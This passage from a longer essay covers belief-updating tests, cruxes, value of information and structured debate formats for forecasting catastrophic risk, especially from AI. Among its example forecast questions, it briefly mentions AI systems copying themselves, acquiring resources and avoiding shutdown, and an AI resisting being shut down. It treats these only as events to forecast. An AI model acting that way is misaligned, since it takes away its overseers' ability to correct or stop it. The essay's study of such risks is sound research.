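In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin turn the expectation rule into a test of a series of forecasts. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

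The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast changes from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The expected value of *p*′ is *p*, so the right side averages zero at every step, and so does the sum over all steps. If the series continues until the outcome is known, the uncertainty ends at zero and the expected movement equals the initial uncertainty.

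Two coin tosses make a simple check. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

Now suppose a forecaster gives monthly probabilities that a certain country will test a nuclear weapon by the end of June, and it doesn't.

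| Month | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | | 0.160 |
| February | 45% | 0.063 | 0.248 |
| March | 15% | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| April | 50% | 0.123 | 0.250 |
| May | 20% | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| End of June | 0% | 0.040 | 0 |

The movement adds up to 0.405, about two and a half times the expected 0.160. This is weak evidence that the forecaster is too jumpy. Movement can't be negative, and for a perfect Bayesian who starts at 20% it must average 0.160, so such a forecaster could have a movement of 0.405 or more up to 40% of the time (0.160 / 0.405). Under Augenblick and Rabin's tighter formula, the 5% cutoff for this starting point is about 2.2, or about two dozen swings of thirty points each.

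A single series can't show that someone moves too little, either. Suppose a politician will lose the election if she makes any gaffe, and she makes none. Her chance of winning may rise by a fraction of a point each day, and an observer who tracks it perfectly will reach certainty with almost no movement. Passing the test also doesn't show that the beliefs are right. A forecaster who reasons perfectly from a mistaken theory will pass, and so will one who misses half the news.

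The test becomes informative when it is applied to many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. A person's excess movement in the first half of a year predicted their excess in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average, so overreacting seems to be a stable habit. A forecaster who answers hundreds of short-range questions could find out whether they overreact.

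The test is much harder to run on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3. A series of estimates that starts at 2% has an expected movement of about 0.02, so reaching that total would take around 150 such series. The formula also implies that, for estimates below 50%, excess movement mostly means that the estimates have risen.

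The limit of *p*/*q* is a more sensitive test when probabilities are small. A Bayesian at 2% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 10%. If they reach it and fall back to 2%, the limit applies again, so the chance of rising from 2% to 10% twice is at most 4%. Someone whose estimate goes from 2% to 10%, back to 2% and up to 10% again has probably been reacting to headlines or moods.

Published series rarely allow even this check. The median in AI Impacts' surveys doubled between the last two rounds, but a Bayesian's estimate can have up to a 50% chance of doubling, and the rounds had different respondents. The prediction market on a lab leak looks worse, since a rational market at 86% would have at most a 19% chance of ever falling to 27%. But 86% was the peak, and choosing the peak afterwards makes the fall look more surprising than it was. The test works only if the starting point is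 chosen before looking at the rest of the series.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

For decades, psychologists thought people mostly change their beliefs too little. In the standard experiment, participants see a few chips drawn from one of two bags and judge which bag they came from. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, surveyed the later experiments and also found that underreaction was far more common than overreaction.

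Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found an early hint that this depends on the strength of the evidence. People came closer to Bayes' rule as each item became less informative. But in the experiments Benjamin surveyed that showed people a single item of this kind, that item pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested weaker evidence.

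In one experiment, 500 people online were told that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades by the same margin. Participants saw the suit of one card and gave the probability of each deck, with a chance of a bonus for accuracy. The more common suit's share of the deck ranged from 50.5%, when a card reveals almost nothing, to about 95%. Nearly everyone adjusted their probabilities in the right direction. But they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, measured in decibans, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the more common suit made up 64% of the deck, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

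Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to these answers. On that curve, a card with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 moves people as much as a ratio of 1.09 should, while a card with a ratio of 20 moves them only as much as a ratio of about 8 should. The pattern held with another 500 people when the starting probability was a third or a quarter instead of a half. It also held when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot. They gave shots in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, about 1.6 times the proper weight, and gave shots in the last quarter less than two-thirds of the proper weight. In the card experiments, the error shrank with practice.

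Much of the news about catastrophic risks is weak evidence with an obvious direction, such as a model misbehaving in a test or a minister making a threat. If the experiments carry over to such news, people will react too strongly to each item. The errors partly cancel for someone who sees alarming and reassuring items in equal numbers, but they build up for someone who sees only one kind. Someone who treated each of a hundred independent items with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 as if it were 1.09 would multiply their odds by several thousand instead of about 130. The same person would react too weakly to the rare finding that should multiply their odds by 20.

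No experiment has tested a run of that length. Participants reacted less to several cards at once than to a single card of the same total strength. The lowest starting probability tested was 25%, far above most estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Augenblick and colleagues also limit their theory to cases where people know which way the evidence points. When people are unsure, the theory predicts that they will react too little, and the two sides of the AI debate often disagree about which way the evidence points.

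Research on forecasting gives some further reason to expect overreaction. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information for two tasks. People underreacted when working out what was already the case but overreacted when predicting what would happen next. Bastianello and Imas (2025) report in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* that overreaction is more common at longer horizons in surveys of economic forecasts. This is relevant because few forecasts look further ahead than those of extinction by 2100.

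A person may become more worried with every new AI model for either of two reasons. They may have failed to account for a foreseeable development, as Carlsmith thinks, in which case they should raise their estimate of the risk now. Or they may be overreacting to weak evidence, in which case they should discount their alarm at future models. The expectation rule can show that their estimates conflict, but not which one to correct.

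Before a new model is released, forecasters can write down three numbers to help them judge later changes in their estimate: the chance that the model will be able to do some specific thing, the probability of catastrophe if it can, and the probability if it can't. If the model can do it and their estimate rises well above the one they wrote down for that case, they can ask what else they have learned since. If they can't name anything, the rise is probably a reaction to seeing the model up close. They then have to decide whether that reaction reflects a real danger they had underestimated, like a recruit's shock in the trenches, or exaggerates the danger, like a nervous passenger's fear on a plane.

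## Finding the questions whose answers would change minds

A crux is a question that can be answered relatively soon and whose answer would change someone's probability for the ultimate question, such as whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. To look for one, a forecaster can estimate the chance of some earlier event, and the probability of catastrophe with and without it. From these estimates, the forecaster can calculate how much they should expect to learn about the ultimate question by finding out whether the event happens. For most events, this is almost nothing. Two people who find a good crux can stop arguing about 2100 and investigate a question they could settle this year, or at least by 2030.

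### Double crux

The simplest way to find a crux is to ask for one. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a procedure called double crux, which Duncan Sabien described in a 2017 essay. It goes roughly like this:

1. The two people state their disagreement in words that both accept.
2. Each of them lists the beliefs behind their view and asks of each one, "If I found out that this was false, would I change my mind?" The beliefs that pass this test are their cruxes.
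3. They compare lists and look for a claim that one of them believes and the other rejects, and that would change either person's mind. That claim is the double crux.
4. They imagine having learned the answer, to check that it really would move them, and then try to find out. If the claim is as hard to settle as the original dispute, they repeat the procedure on the claim.

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance of nuclear war within twenty years and Ben gives 1%. Ana worries about false alarms, and says she would drop to 2% if she learned that several independent checks had stood between every past false alarm and a launch. Ben assumes there were always several checks, and says he would go up to 6% if he learned that a single officer's decision had ever been the only thing preventing a launch. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that such a case occurred, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Their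 odds of war now differ by a factor of 11. If historians find such a case, Ana will be at 12% and Ben at 6%, a factor of about 2. If historians show that there wasn't one, Ana will be at 2% and Ben at about 0.4%, a factor of about 5. Either answer would bring them closer, and they can look for the answer in archives instead of waiting twenty years.

The procedure works less well for someone whose opinion rests on many small considerations, since no single one would change their mind. Such a person may name the most respectable reason instead of admitting that they don't have a crux. It helps to ask how much each answer would shift their opinion, as Ana and Ben did, because the shifts can then be compared.

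### How much one person would learn

Rosenberg and colleagues rank cruxes by their value of information (VOI), the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain either way. It is highest at 50%, where it equals one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a crux has a probability *q* of turning out yes, and the person would move to *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no, then

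VOI = H(*p*) − [*q* H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)]

The person only has to supply *p*, *q* and *p*₁. Since today's probability must equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, *p*₀ is (*p* − *q p*₁) / (1 − *q*). If this is negative, the three numbers are inconsistent.

In one of the project's examples, a person gives existential catastrophe a 25% chance and has found a crux that is 20% likely to resolve yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, so a no would have to raise it to 29.7%.

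| | Chance of this answer | Probability of catastrophe | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.811 |
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |

The expected entropy afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or 0.769 bits, so the VOI is 0.042 bits. This person could learn at most 0.811 bits, by finding out whether the catastrophe will happen, and the crux provides about 5% of that. They would be a little less certain after a "no" than before, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is.

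The percentage is useful for comparing people who start far apart. A sceptic at 1% might have a crux that is also 20% likely, where a yes would move them to 3.37% and a no to 0.41%. The VOI of that crux is only 0.0075 bits, less than a fifth of the other person's. But the sceptic starts with only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so the crux would remove about 9% of it.

Ranking cruxes by likelihood ratio instead of VOI leaves out how likely each crux is to occur. In the 25% example, a yes has a ratio of about 0.2, or 7 decibans against catastrophe. An event that would take the same person from 25% to 90% has a ratio of 27, or 14 decibans in favour, so it is much stronger evidence. But if it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, its VOI is 0.0014 bits, a thirtieth of the other crux's, because the person will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, as they expected. Dai, Piao and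 colleagues (2026) repeat this objection to likelihood ratios in *CruxBench* and credit it to the 2023 project's researchers.

Unlikely events with large ratios still matter for designing a warning system, and Rosenberg and colleagues list them separately as "red flags". One is a pair of AI disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion in damage, and the second at least ten times as bad. The median sceptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if both disasters happened, but gave that only a 0.25% chance.

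It can make sense to act before a question with a high VOI is answered, since a safety measure may be worth taking whether the probability of catastrophe is 6.2% or 25%.

### Whether the answer would bring two people closer

Someone can learn a lot from a crux without moving any closer to the person they disagree with. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate a value of discrimination (VOD), which is the current gap between two people's probability estimates minus the gap they expect after learning the answer. A positive VOD means they expect to converge, and a negative one means they expect to move further apart.

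The gap is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference in log odds. This equals the sum of each person's expected gain, in logarithmic score, from switching to the other's probability if the other were right. The calculation also needs a single probability for the crux, which the two people usually disagree about too. That probability comes from the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together.

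Their best shared crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The pair in the middle of the ranking for this question were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake thought a yes was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely, which gives a combined probability of 22.2%.

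| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap in decibans | Points × decibans / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 21.7 | 4.93 |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 23.0 | 6.96 |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 20.9 | 4.01 |

Weighting the last column by 22.2% and 77.8% gives 4.66, about 5% below the current value. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap in points and report a fall from 22.7 to 21.5. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives 21.7. By either method, the project's best shared crux would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement.

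Even this small convergence depends on whose probability one uses for the crux. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect their own estimate to fall on average and Blake's hardly moves whatever the answer. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks Yael is likely to get reassuring news. When only one of two people would react to a crux, the gap in points can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. That is a good reason for the double-crux rule that one person should believe the claim and the other reject it.

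The most divisive question in the project was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of existential catastrophe had halved. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Riley, a concerned participant, put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the answer was yes and raise it to 33.8% if it was no. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave a yes a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%. Combining their odds makes a no more likely than Riley thought, so the expected gap between their probabilities of catastrophe grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

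### What the 2023 project found

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Many came from calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of the most promising ideas into precise questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four questions that had looked especially good.

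For some of the questions, the table shows the median share of a participant's uncertainty that the answer would remove, and the median probability that the answer is yes. All of these questions are about events by 2030.

| Question | Concerned: chance | Concerned: share removed | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
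| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.00% |
| METR finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |
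| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

These shares are small partly because people in the same group had different cruxes. If each participant could choose their own best question, the median share would be 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers were solving the alignment problem, while the sceptics cared more about whether AI would seek power or do harm, and whether anyone would develop a technology that could kill everybody. So a research project that answered one group's questions might do very little to persuade the other. The METR question was the exception. Counting both a quick and a more careful version, it was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question was the most convergent for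 more than seven pairs. Nearly everyone would become more worried if the answer were yes, although a few concerned participants thought it would be reassuring if evaluators were good enough to catch such abilities by 2030.

For both camps, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether their own peers would change their minds. The concerned group would also learn something from a change among superforecasters, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from a change among alignment researchers. One sceptic wrote that their response would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more than deference, and that participants expected their peers to change their minds only if something surprising had come to light. That seems reasonable, but a change of mind among peers is an unhelpful crux because it doesn't tell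 anyone what to investigate. If everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, nobody will. A better follow-up is to ask what evidence would persuade those peers, and to use that as the crux.

Six questions had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including some on popular topics of debate, such as whether the US government would require testing of AI models before release and whether AI would become a partisan issue. More than half of each group thought that 4% economic growth had little to do with the risk, and many didn't find that rate very surprising. Some questions may have failed because of their wording. Both groups considered it important whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed papers demonstrating this had no value, since some participants thought such papers would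 be easy to produce.

Participants also disagreed about whether very rapid growth, defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a year before 2070, would be a bad sign. The concerned group's median probability of such growth was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would be less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way. People who argue about whether AI will cause an economic explosion might do better to settle first whether one would be a reason to worry more or less about catastrophe.

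The cruxes may be weak because events before 2030 have little bearing on the dispute, but there are other explanations. Participants may have missed the best questions. They also made forecasts for one crux at a time, so nobody knows how far they would move if several surprising things happened together, and the shares in the table can't be added to find out because the questions overlap. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines a technicality in a laboratory test. Most of the rankings are also unreliable, because each group had only eleven people. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, the top few questions for the concerned group kept their places, but many of the others changed order.

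### Interviews that build a tree

Cruxes can come from individuals as well as from pairs of opponents. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that branches towards the ultimate question. It shows a probability for each event and a revised probability of catastrophe if that event happens.

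At the start of the interview, the expert gives a probability for the ultimate question, which in this study was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then picks an early date, often 2030, and asks what might happen by then that would noticeably change the estimate. The expert brainstorms events, chooses one that is at least 10% likely, and gives a new probability assuming it has happened. They then repeat this for a later date, still assuming the first event has happened.

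A tree for pandemics might start with an expert who gives a 2% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The expert might think it 10% likely that a laboratory leak will kill at least 10,000 people by 2035, and raise their estimate of the catastrophe to 4% if one does. After such a leak, they might give governments a 50% chance of setting up international inspections by 2050, and put the risk of catastrophe at 2% with inspections and 6% without them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the advantage of a tree over a list. A tree can show that the question about inspections may matter much more after a leak than it does today.

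After the interviews, McCaslin and colleagues turned the experts' rough ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. They drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases in which the rules would produce a yes even though the intended event hadn't happened, or a no even though it had. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, because a question with a nearly certain answer has little VOI. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction.

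The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The best interview question was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively. Answering it would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. One of the more informative near-term questions was whether AI systems would shut people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

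The ninefold advantage is less impressive than it sounds. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones for their bearing on extinction, whereas the interviewees knew they could win $1,000 if one of their questions was among the most valuable. A harder test would compare the trees with questions that the same experts wrote in ten minutes without an interview. There were also only eight raters, mostly sceptical of the danger, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. In a separate set of ratings, experts were more interested than superforecasters in whether anyone had managed to align AI, which fits the split between the camps in the 2023 project.

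VOI also depends on people predicting their own reactions correctly. A forecaster may say that an AI disaster would triple their estimate and then, when one happens, find reasons why it doesn't count. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as their questions resolve in 2030. The method is also expensive, so they suggest shortening the interviews, finishing only one or two questions from each, and using language models for some of the work.

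### Cruxes proposed by AI systems

Dai and colleagues tested whether language models can find good cruxes, judging them by real changes in opinion instead of predicted ones. They took 293 questions on politics, economics and other topics from Polymarket, a betting site whose prices serve as probabilities. Each of eight models read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed one crux that should have an answer within a 30-day window. Another model then worked out the answer and when it became known. They compared the question's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with its average in the 24 hours after.

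They could see the price only after the answer that actually occurred, so they couldn't calculate the VOI of any single crux. But if today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, the average size of the price changes, on a suitable logarithmic measure, equals the average VOI. This condition held closely in their data.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. A moment chosen at random from the window scored 0.007 bits, and the moment of the largest price change, chosen in hindsight, scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. No forecaster could reach the hindsight score, since some price jumps come from surprises or noise, but there is a lot of room for improvement. The cruxes had some practical value. When the researchers told three other models how Claude's cruxes had turned out, the models' average Brier score on the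 original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

Wording made a large difference here too. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market price moved when the police arrested two people, which gave Claude's crux 0.135 bits. Prosecutors brought charges four days later, when the price had already moved, so the stricter crux got 0.002 bits.

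Price changes can have causes unrelated to the crux, which makes the scores noisy. The experiment also left out the newest models, because they might have seen the outcomes in training. The models' scores correlated strongly with their general ability (0.90, though among only eight models), so newer ones would probably do better. It is less clear whether success on market questions that resolve within months carries over to the question of extinction by 2100, which has no reliable market price.

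A model may also be unable to say what its own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times and compared the written reasoning. They counted a question as a crux if the forecasts took different sides on it and the answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict those cruxes without seeing the forecasts. Before one basketball game, the model named free-throw shooting as a possibly decisive factor, but one thing the forecasts disagreed on was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

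The researchers combined the list of predicted cruxes with the list of questions on which the forecasts split, grouped the questions that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists. Across 59 basketball games, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from. For 15 events on Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. The two lists therefore contained largely different questions.

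Most of the models were small, and for the Metaculus events the model predicting the cruxes hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts used. The comparison also counts every crux equally, so the missed ones may not have mattered much. Still, as a precaution, anyone using a model to find cruxes can collect a dozen separate forecasts with reasons and look for where they differ, instead of asking the model for a list. The same might work with people. Nobody in the study tested that, but most of the human cruxes described so far came from people saying in advance what would change their minds.

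AI systems may also not be good at the conditional forecasts that VOI depends on. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when FRI tested models on conditional questions, they did significantly worse and didn't seem to fully understand the task. Researchers who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. FRI is working on a better test. Until the results are in, it would be sensible to use AI systems to propose cruxes and leave the conditional probabilities to people.

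### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

People can easily misread a crux as a claim about what causes catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster says their probability of catastrophe would be higher if the government passed strict AI laws. They may expect governments to pass such laws only after something frightening had happened, so the laws would be a sign of danger even if they reduced it.

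Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will look alarming by 2030. Strict laws are 80% likely if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't. These laws cut the risk of catastrophe by 40% whether or not AI looks alarming.

| | Chance of strict laws | Risk without laws | Risk with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks alarming (30%) | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| AI doesn't look alarming (70%) | 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

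The overall risk is 4.8% in futures with strict laws and 1.8% in futures without them, because most futures with strict laws are ones in which AI looks alarming. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a reader who took them as advice would wrongly conclude that the laws more than double the risk. To find the effect of the laws, one has to keep the chance of alarming AI at 30% and change only the laws. The risk is then 2.2% if governments always pass them and 3.7% if they never do.

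Rosenberg and colleagues asked for probabilities "conditional on" each event, and believe that most participants considered everything the event would reveal about the world. That is the right reading for a crux, because someone who learns that a law has passed also learns about the circumstances that led to it. But it means that the results can't show which policies participants thought would help. When Koçak and colleagues sorted disagreements about AI risk, they found that the most common root disagreements were about causal claims. A conditional forecast doesn't settle these unless both sides also agree about what else tends to accompany the event.

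One remedy is to ask for more conditional forecasts. In the example, a forecaster who gives separate answers for alarming and unalarming AI will show that laws lower the risk in both cases. Alexander describes a similar approach to the question of whether electing Democrats harms the economy. A bad economy may itself help them win, so the forecaster should compare futures in which the economy was in the same state before the election. Ten such background facts, each either true or false, make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. The list must include every important fact that influences both the event and the outcome, and exclude consequences of the event. Someone who compared only futures with the same level of AI safety after the laws passed would miss the effect they wanted to measure.

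Causal forecasts are hard to check, since nobody can rerun an election with the other winner. FRI is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what difference it makes. They can compare an AI's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with what happens in the game. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to predict than a game, but thinks the *differences* in accuracy between the three kinds of forecast might be similar in both.

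## Running a structured exchange between opponents

Two people who have written down their priors, likelihood ratios and cruxes still have to talk, and ordinary conversation can bias their judgment. The first number mentioned tends to pull later estimates towards it. Senior people get more attention than their evidence deserves, and someone who has defended a figure in public is reluctant to change it. Researchers have designed several formats to limit these effects. In some, a group works towards one estimate, and in others, opponents work out how to test their disagreement. The two most thorough attempts to use a structured exchange on the probability of catastrophe, in 2022 and 2023, changed very few minds.

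### Private estimates before and after discussion

The best-known format is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed in the 1950s. It works like this:

1. An organiser sends every expert the same question. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
2. The organiser sends back an anonymous summary with the median, the range of the middle half, and the reasons behind the highest and lowest answers.
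3. The experts answer again. Anyone who stays far from the median explains why.
4. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing much, then reports the final median and spread.

In an early RAND study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the final answers were accurate.

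Delphi suits a large or scattered group, or one in which junior members might defer to senior ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used Delphi to survey 272 specialists, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Its drawback is that the experts never question each other directly, so two of them can interpret the same question differently in every round without anyone noticing.

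Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which suits groups small enough to hold a discussion. Each member first looks into the question alone and privately writes down a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best estimate. A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ but doesn't have to agree. Each member then privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

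Suppose five people estimate the chance that a laboratory accident will start an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people by 2035. Their first answers are 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 30%. They then discuss their reasons. The person at 30% realises they had counted any outbreak of unknown origin, and drops to 8%. The person at 1% hadn't heard that the flu strain that reappeared in 1977 probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and goes up to 3%. Two others move up by one point each. The average falls from 8.4% to 4.8%, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 16 decibans to less than 5. More than half of that narrowing came from correcting a misreading of the question rather than from evidence about laboratories.

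The evidence that these formats improve accuracy is fairly good, at least for questions whose answers researchers can check. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of Delphi experiments, Delphi groups did better than the plain average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two, and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five, worse in one, and about the same in two. However, many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking experts to estimate the chance of nuclear war. IDEA's developers tested it on geopolitical events and on the condition of the Great Barrier Reef, and found that second estimates were usually better than first ones.

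Answers in a Delphi study nearly always move closer together, but people drift towards a median they have just seen even when nobody has given them a reason to. If the majority is wrong, this drift makes a dissenter who was right less accurate. An organiser can guard against it by asking everyone who changes their answer to name the argument or fact that persuaded them.

### Adversarial collaboration

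Delphi and IDEA don't require anyone to confront an opponent. In an adversarial collaboration, people with rival views run a project together:

1. Each side states the other's case until the other side accepts the summary as fair.
2. Before they collect any data, both sides agree on what results would move each of them, and in which direction.
3. A neutral umpire oversees the work and settles disputes about procedure.
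4. The two sides publish the results together, including whatever they still disagree about.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the first explicit case of adversarial collaboration to a 1988 paper on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained very different results, so they designed new experiments together, with a mutual colleague as mediator. They found that much of the difference arose because Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had explained them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later promoted the method as an alternative to the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which each side writes alone and seldom concedes anything.

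Most of the evidence on how adversarial collaborations turn out comes from the participants. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 scholars who had taken part in one, and 29, from 13 projects, replied. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One wrote that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Most found the work harder than an ordinary project and thought the results were better.

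These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every reply came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, and none came from anyone who had abandoned a collaboration. The scholars also judged the quality of their own papers. Since many of the partnerships had started by chance, the participants may have been unusually willing to cooperate. Some organisers now try to arrange these projects more systematically. For example, *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024) describes a programme at a neuroscience conference that forms teams of scientists with differing views and has them agree on ways to resolve the debate.

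Even a completed project can miss the main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, gives two reasons. All sides have to make a prediction about every experiment, but supporters of a theory that wasn't designed for the experiment can make one only by adding assumptions. They then have little confidence in the prediction and can blame the assumptions if it fails. The search for a test that everyone accepts can also lead the sides to settle for testing peripheral questions.

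The same difficulty is worse for the probability of catastrophe. Opponents can't run an experiment on human extinction, so they have to use questions about the nearer future. A question that both sides can answer by 2030 may have little to do with why they disagree about 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. FRI recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly on particular dangers. Participants estimated the chances of nuclear, biological, AI and other disasters, along with dozens of shorter-term events. The organisers wanted people to state their starting points openly. The economist Ezra Karger, who led the research, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants in policy debates rarely do this.

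The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, either all superforecasters or all experts, and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions and wrote shared summaries of the arguments.
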